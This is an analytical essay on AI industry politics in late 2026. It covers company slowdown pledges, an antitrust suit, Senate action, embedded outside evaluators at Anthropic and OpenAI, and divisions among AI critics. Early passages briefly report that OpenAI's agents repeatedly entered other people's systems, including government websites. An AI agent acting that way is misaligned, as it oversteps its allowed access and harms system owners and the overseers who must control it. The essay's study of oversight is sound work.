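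On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". OpenAI's Sam Altman said the same day that he agreed and would match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay but did not make similar commitments.

Both men had publicly raised concerns about the pace of AI development before Coxon resigned. Amodei had said at Davos in January that AI was advancing too fast, and had signed the staff letter in July. Altman had told a podcast that month that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", and said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Over the weekend before the resignation, OpenAI had published several warnings, including an essay by Pachocki about AI that improves itself. In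 September the two executives went further and made specific promises, within four days of a resignation that dominated the news. The resignation probably hurried them, and may have made it harder for either to promise less than the other.

OpenAI's later pause, on 25 September, may have had a different cause. Politico reported that day that the company's agents had accessed American government websites, and three days later OpenAI decided not to release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. OpenAI had repeatedly found its agents in other people's systems, which gave it reason to stop training even without prompting from a former employee of a competitor.

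### How long the slowdown lasted

The companies' promises were hard to judge because the companies were still developing new models. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. By mid-November, about seven weeks after withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked second among all models.

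On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. These are changes in conduct, the fifth level of effect. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and he did not present it as an answer to Coxon. The delay's benefit may be small. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, no doubt partly because smaller-scale research continued.

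### The lawsuit over the slowdown

In September, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They alleged that the companies had violated antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.

Their theory has some legal basis. The law generally bars competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and subscribers could argue that they are paying for worse models than competition would have given them. The companies can reply that each made its own decision and announced it publicly. Altman made this reply more difficult the day before Amodei's essay, when he said in an interview that he favoured a coordinated slowdown and hinted that discussions were already under way. Amodei had written that some kinds of coordination would need an antitrust exemption from the government.

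Cases like this usually take years, so by December the suit mattered mainly as a warning to company lawyers. It also gave developers a respectable reason to do less than they had promised. The suit makes the July letter's request look better, because companies would run much less legal risk by following a government scheme than by reaching an understanding among themselves.

### Congress and the White House

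Politicians of both parties responded quickly to Coxon. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. The resignation also reportedly prompted talks in the Senate. These responses are all examples of the first level of effect, attention.

It did not lead to a law. Later in September, as Lau and colleagues record, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Fast-tracking a bill in the Senate normally requires unanimous consent, so a single senator can block it, and these defeats do not show how a full vote would have gone. No one had secured a full vote by early December. At the state level, Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

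President Trump rejected the warnings. He called them a "hoax" in September, then on 19 September blamed Democrats for the rising concern and promised that his administration would not stifle the industry's growth. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that included outside testing and government power to block risky training. Trump's adviser David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by a company to shape rules in its own favour, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). This suspicion deserves an answer, since Anthropic could afford a costly testing regime more easily than a small competitor could. It applies less well to Coxon, who had given up his shares in the company.

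Nevertheless, on 29 September Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies committed to internal controls, oversight teams, independent external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The accord was voluntary, so it counts as a company promise even though a president signed it. It also suited Trump, who opposed new regulation, because he could respond to public alarm without asking Congress for anything. Coxon's resignation and a month of disclosures about agents breaking into outside systems had both contributed to that alarm.

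Critics complained that Coxon's warning offered no remedy. He said companies were racing recklessly but did not identify a model, a test or a broken rule, so an agency would not have known what to inspect. The signatories of the July letter had at least made a request, and William Saunders had given senators specific proposals in 2024. But a person can be right about a danger without knowing how to prevent it, and by September there were many proposed remedies, including several bills that Congress had not passed.

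### Robinson's departure from OpenAI

David Robinson saw safety testing more closely than Coxon did. He had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), wrote the safety reports for 12 launches. Outsiders rely heavily on such reports to learn how a company tested a model. He resigned after three and a half years, and on 3 October published an essay in *The Atlantic* arguing that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough".

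Robinson objected to OpenAI's basic method of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He cited the Hugging Face breach and wanted safeguards like those of the nuclear industry (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it continued to strengthen its safety and security practices.

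Robinson's argument needs no inside information, since anyone can see that trial and error becomes a worse method as each error does more harm. He also draws on his experience to judge whether OpenAI's culture leaves enough time for care between launches, and the *New York Times* report about dismissed warnings, published four days before his essay, supports him. But a regulator can't easily inspect culture. It could more easily have acted on a particular report that made a test sound more thorough than it was, if Robinson knew of one.

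Coxon's resignation followed reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, but no report linked his departure to theirs. By December OpenAI had agreed to give more outsiders access but had not publicly adopted the safeguards he wanted.

### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

Amodei's September essay committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had started giving this access to a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment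 and workspace.

METR's staff began work at Anthropic before Coxon left, on 12 August, almost four weeks before his post, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They stayed until 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They reviewed internal benchmark results for released and unreleased models, computing use, staff numbers and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR still did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

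The results came out on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falling to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. The July signatories and Coxon had described the danger of AI speeding up AI development, and the public now had an outside estimate of that effect.

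METR also disagreed with Anthropic in print. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the point at which the company is supposed to become more careful. To make the same view public, a staff member would have had to leak it, resign or persuade a manager.

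Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can remove evidence. For the November assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

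This reason is plausible, and it would apply to almost any good evidence about how quickly a company's research is advancing. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which they would not learn from an ordinary company report. They still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR said was open to several interpretations. Giving a regulator an unredacted copy would solve much of this problem, because a government agency will not train a competing model.

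SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the people it assesses, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Its disagreement about the threshold is some evidence that it can be critical anyway. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because although Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

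OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. Having four assessors reduces dependence on any one organisation's judgement, but it may also mean that none of them sees enough to connect problems in different areas.

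### Will staff talk to them?

An evaluator who works in the building could give staff a new way to object without going to the press or resigning. Coxon's main fear was that competition would lead Anthropic to skip steps in its oversight. METR could ask a team whether it had skipped any, then look at the records. Staff often know where a problem is, and an evaluator can confirm it without relying on one person's word.

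Anthropic had around 5,600 employees on LinkedIn in July, so METR's sample of about 15 interviews covered only roughly one in 370. The evaluators can also learn from documents and ordinary conversation, and a few well-chosen engineers may know most of what matters about training. But if the company can redact a report, it can read it before publication, and a manager might recognise who supplied a detail even if the report did not name them.

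Staff also have money at stake. Anthropic was about to sell shares when METR visited, so interviewees with equity had a reason to be reassuring. But three of the company's safety researchers had just agreed publicly on X that its technology might kill everyone, and people willing to write that under their own names would probably be frank with an evaluator. OpenAI's staff may be more guarded, because assessors arrived there weeks after the company dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak.

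The law does not help much here, because California's whistleblower statutes do not cover reports to a private nonprofit such as METR. An employee who answers METR's questions with the company's permission should not be breaching confidentiality. An employee who wants to approach METR uninvited, with information the company would rather it did not see, could be safer writing to the attorney general instead.

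## Divisions among critics of AI companies, 2020 to 2026

Embedded evaluators and outspoken staff give outsiders more information about AI developers, but they still have to decide what to demand. Critics disagree about which dangers matter most, whether to work inside the companies, and whether to slow AI development or ban part of it. Tobacco companies tried to exploit similar disagreements in the 1990s, and AI companies would have the same reason to do so.

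### Present harms and catastrophic risks

The ethics camp concentrates on harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, surveillance and exploitative labour practices, while the safety camp concentrates on catastrophes that more capable systems might cause, including human extinction. The two camps clashed publicly in 2023, when more than 2,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI research. The letter cited the paper that had led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Gebru and three co-authors agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained of "fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's institute, DAIR, describes the harms of AI as "real and present" and attributes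 them to what people and corporations do.

The ethics camp's best argument is that present harms have victims who can testify, and that courts can hold the companies responsible, often under existing law. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argues that technology companies are more comfortable discussing unproven threats than military systems that are "already used to kill people" (ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026)). Some in this camp take safety seriously but want better evidence. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute separates real safety concerns from what AI Now Institute's *Press* page calls "unsubstantiated extinction claims", and recommends established risk assessment methods.

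The safety camp's best reply is that nobody can sue a company after an extinction, so waiting for proof of harm means waiting too long. When the journal *Nature* urged people in 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", the philosopher Huw Price answered in *Big bang, low bar* that a very large possible disaster deserves attention even at a low probability. For example, a 0.1% chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 8 million lives. But nobody knows how to measure such a probability. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes seriously the risk of AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

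Many critics fit neither description, and Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) called the split a false binary in *Views on AI aren't binary*. The digital rights group Fight for the Future has long campaigned against AI surveillance and warfare. In the group's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), director Evan Greer demanded regulation that would hold companies accountable for past harm "while also preventing future harm". Schlosberg and Jones wrote *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (2026) for an environmental group that opposes data centres.

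Academic researchers in the two fields mostly ignore each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used an AI model to classify 3,555 papers and found that 95.4% did not engage with the other field. Only 32 papers were openly confrontational, and 59 were attempts to find common ground. Lack of engagement need not mean hostility, since a paper on a technical method may have no reason to mention the other field. Researchers in both fields also worried about transparency and inadequate governance, the subjects most relevant to external oversight.

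Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same camp, either safety or ethics. But about half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, so the camps are probably less separate than their collaborations suggest.

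### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In *Regulation Should Target AI's Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities*, the journalist Paris Marx told Goodman (2026) that science fiction and delusion were distracting people from real harms. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) made a similar case about data centres and "AI war machines".

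The best test of this claim is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments in the first half of 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group, which read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments also how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

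The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants still thought more likely. In the second experiment, the existential headlines appeared to distract from immediate harms, lowering their rated impact by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the drop.

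These experiments are good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both kinds of danger. But participants could give both a high rating without having to choose between them, whereas a legislature that spends time on one has less time for the other. Participants also read a few headlines once, which is very different from months of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

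Suppose a committee holds ten hearings on AI a year, eight of them about present harms. After warnings about extinction, it splits its hearings equally between present harms and catastrophic risks. If public alarm has also led it to hold 16 hearings a year, present harms still get eight. If it still holds ten, they get five. Their share falls from 80% to 50% in both cases, but they get fewer hearings only in the second. Critics who complain that present harms get a smaller share of attention therefore need to show that the total did not grow.

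Governments' actions are mixed evidence on whether extinction warnings distract from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI followed a wave of such warnings in 2023 but still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. At the AI Safety Summit in Britain days later, three of the four discussions of risks concerned catastrophic ones. Legislators can also resist a distraction once somebody points it out. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not divert policymakers from more immediate problems.

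Some critics also argue that the industry encourages talk of extinction because such talk brings in investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success attracted investment and the resulting race made people more afraid. It also notes that OpenAI's agreements with staff restricted discussion of all harms, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to promote talk of extinction. But it accepts that executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could well distract from present harms.

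Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that concerns such as jobs and mental health mobilise the public better than extinction does. Ten months later, Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction reached a far larger audience than earlier resignations had. So far, though, voters have acted mainly on local harms, by rejecting data centres in the November 2026 elections.

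### Inside or outside, slower or never

Amodei defends working inside a developer with what he calls the "race to the top". He argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing that safeguards are practical, and that it has far more influence as one of the leading companies. Staff who stay can also examine unreleased models and object before a decision is final. But their work may also help the company compete, which would give its rivals a reason to move faster.

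Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for outside pressure in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He says he is unsure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology more safely than a competitor would, but argues that anyone who tries must also do everything in their power to "change the circumstances" that make the race seem necessary. Outsiders can demand this without risking their jobs or shares, but they depend on insiders for much of what they know, so pressure from outside and pressure from inside are each weaker alone.

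A slowdown and a ban also rest on different judgements. Amodei wants a slower pace and stronger testing but opposes a general pause. Sanders and Casar would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced research until the United States has a strict safety regime, and seek international treaties (Phillips, 2026, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*). The best argument for a ban is that a delay helps only if somebody uses the time to learn how to control a superintelligent system, and nobody can promise that. The best argument for a slowdown is that it can start now and preserve more of AI's benefits, whereas a ban requires lawmakers to define a technology that does not yet exist.

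Phillips also describes a dispute among left-wing critics, many of whom call the alarm about AI "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. Yet supporters of a ban, a slowdown or tighter rules on present uses would all need outsiders to see what developers are doing. They could campaign together for that access without first agreeing on how to use it.

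### The statement against Anthropic

Anthropic's admirers point out that its researchers have publicly said AI might kill everyone, that its leaders ask for regulation, and that it refused the Pentagon's terms. Its opponents object that it is rushing to build the same technology it warns about.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories wrote that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first". They accused it of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation", and concluded that it "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports the Center's more specific charges that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage,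 had in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and had lobbied to weaken safety bills.

More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included Soares and the leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed, as did Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Émile Torres, a philosopher known for attacking the ideas behind much of the safety camp. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, said members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

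Anthropic does not appear to have replied to the statement directly. But Amodei had answered several of the same charges in October, after Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode listed nine actions that seemed to contradict Anthropic's concern for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Amodei listed decisions that had cost the company money, including strict safeguards against biological weapons and the delay of its Mythos model. He said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed. He accepted that the company could have handled three of Calvin's examples better, including a draft federal bill that would override parts of state law. He defended the change to Anthropic's commitments on pausing as necessary flexibility.

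Amodei and the signatories mostly agree that Anthropic weakened its commitments to pause, but disagree about whether it was right to. Flexibility is useful to a company whose circumstances change, but outsiders cannot rely on a promise the company can rewrite when it becomes hard to keep. The charge about lobbying is harder to settle, because Anthropic supported SB 53 but also drafted a bill that would have limited what states could do. Mowshowitz thinks a company can be "the best given the alternatives" and still not be good enough.

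### Agreeing on one sentence for opposite reasons

The statement is hard to dismiss as the work of one faction because its signatories come from different camps. Verdon and Soares are unlikely to share the same blind spots, so their agreement is also better evidence than two signatures from the same camp. But they may agree on less than it seems, since an accelerationist could sign because Anthropic's warnings encourage regulation, and a safety researcher because Anthropic does not act on those warnings. Their agreement supports the charge that the company's words and conduct conflict, but it is much weaker evidence of how dangerous the company's models are.

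The coalition avoided these disagreements by making no specific request. If Congress proposed mandatory outside audits, Soares would probably want them to be stricter, while Verdon would probably oppose them. In the 2025 campaign over OpenAI's restructuring, by contrast, charities and former employees had different concerns but made the same request. They asked the attorneys general to use their powers, which the officials could do without knowing each person's reasons for asking.

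Singling out one company may also discourage candour. The signatories acknowledged that Anthropic's rivals were racing too, but criticised Anthropic because it alone marketed itself as a safety company. If admitting a danger attracts more criticism than ignoring it, other developers will learn to ignore dangers. The signatories could fairly reply that a reputation for safety attracts staff, investors and political influence, so somebody should check whether Anthropic deserves it.

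The statement got attention, which is the first level of effect, but no clear further response. Anthropic's share sale went ahead the next day and raised more than $81 billion.

### Attacks on motives

Opponents often answer a warning about AI by asking what the person giving it has to gain. ABC News reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had used Coxon's post to present themselves as cautious leaders just before they needed money from investors. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years. Both accounts could be true, since a company can promote itself with a warning it sincerely believes.

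Critics on both the left and the right have made the charge of regulatory capture. David Sacks made it against Amodei's proposed legislation, as an argument against new rules. Gebru made it in arguing for the enforcement of existing laws, telling Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that the companies' stance was "a ploy for regulatory capture" that would spare them from liability under those laws.

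A rule's details are better evidence of regulatory capture than a company's support for it. SB 53 does not require small competitors to publish safety frameworks, so Anthropic's support for it is weak evidence of capture. A federal law that stopped states from blocking dangerous products would benefit Anthropic directly, so suspicion of its draft bill is more reasonable.

Other attacks allege secret funding or party politics. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) sorted more than 10,000 posts on X into nine lines of attack, such as calling safety advocates a "doomer cult" or linking them to the "woke left". Each line of attack surged after Coxon resigned. Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts connected with the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and industry-backed political groups, including Leading the Future.

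This evidence is better for identifying who joined the backlash than who caused it. Johnston chose accounts because they were promoting these arguments, and some of the busiest had no known ties to the industry. He also runs the Midas Project, which OpenAI had subpoenaed, and he later signed the statement against Anthropic. He acknowledges that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI.

Lambert's account of Coxon is useful because he rejects Coxon's view of extinction but believes Coxon was sincere. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* and had probably asked campaigners to share his post. Lambert considers this normal publicity, not proof of a conspiracy or regulatory capture.

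A person's motives matter most when listeners have to take that person's word. Attacks on Coxon could therefore do more damage than Facebook's attacks on Frances Haugen, who had documents to support her claims.

### Has division cost the public any oversight?

There would be good evidence that division among critics had defeated a measure if a legislator who decided the outcome gave that division as a reason, or if a group of critics withheld support that would have changed a close vote. The table shows the results of this test for four measures.

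| Measure | What happened | Evidence that division mattered | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's outside ethics council, 2019 | Google dissolved it | Strong: staff campaigned against one member | Google chose not to replace it |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | The governor vetoed it | Weak: he objected that it ignored smaller models, as a critic of present harms might | Lobbying by companies, investors and members of Congress |
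| AI safety bills in the Senate, September 2026 | Republican senators blocked fast-tracking | None known | A single senator can object, and the president opposed new regulation |
| A federal AI law overriding state laws, 2026 | Congress had not passed one by early December | Possible: safety advocates disagree about the terms | Disputes over state powers and the strength of federal rules |

The Google council, which had no binding powers, is the only measure that clearly collapsed because critics disagreed about who should do the overseeing.

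Lobbying and federal politics explain more. Even a united movement would have needed President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. It would also have faced the argument that an American slowdown helps China. ABC News reported that Trump has said talk of AI's risks to humanity is designed to help China. Even without that accusation, the argument has some force, because Chinese developers could catch up if only American companies slowed down.

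The camps have also cooperated on oversight. Margaret Mitchell, one of Gebru's co-authors, testified at the same Senate hearing as Toner and Saunders, who were mainly concerned about more advanced AI. She also signed the same letter against OpenAI's restructuring as Hinton. The federal whistleblower bill also had broad support but still had not passed, so agreement among critics is not enough to get a law through Congress.

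Division may still have done damage that nobody can measure. A politician who wants to ignore a warning about extinction can quote a left-wing critic who calls it hype, and Johnston found a few such critics in the backlash. But the split looks like honest disagreement. Gebru and her colleagues had set out their concerns about language models by 2021, well before AI executives began calling for a slowdown. There is also no known leaked company plan to divide AI's critics like the plans in the tobacco files.

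The dispute over state laws could become the first clear case. As in the 1997 tobacco settlement, campaigners may have to decide whether national rules are worth giving up powers states already have. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's draft was not clearly better than no law, because it would override so much state law. Critics who expect Congress to do nothing for years might accept those terms, while those who expect states to keep passing stronger laws would refuse. The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 elections may make this choice more pressing, since disagreement among critics matters most when a law has a realistic chance of passing.
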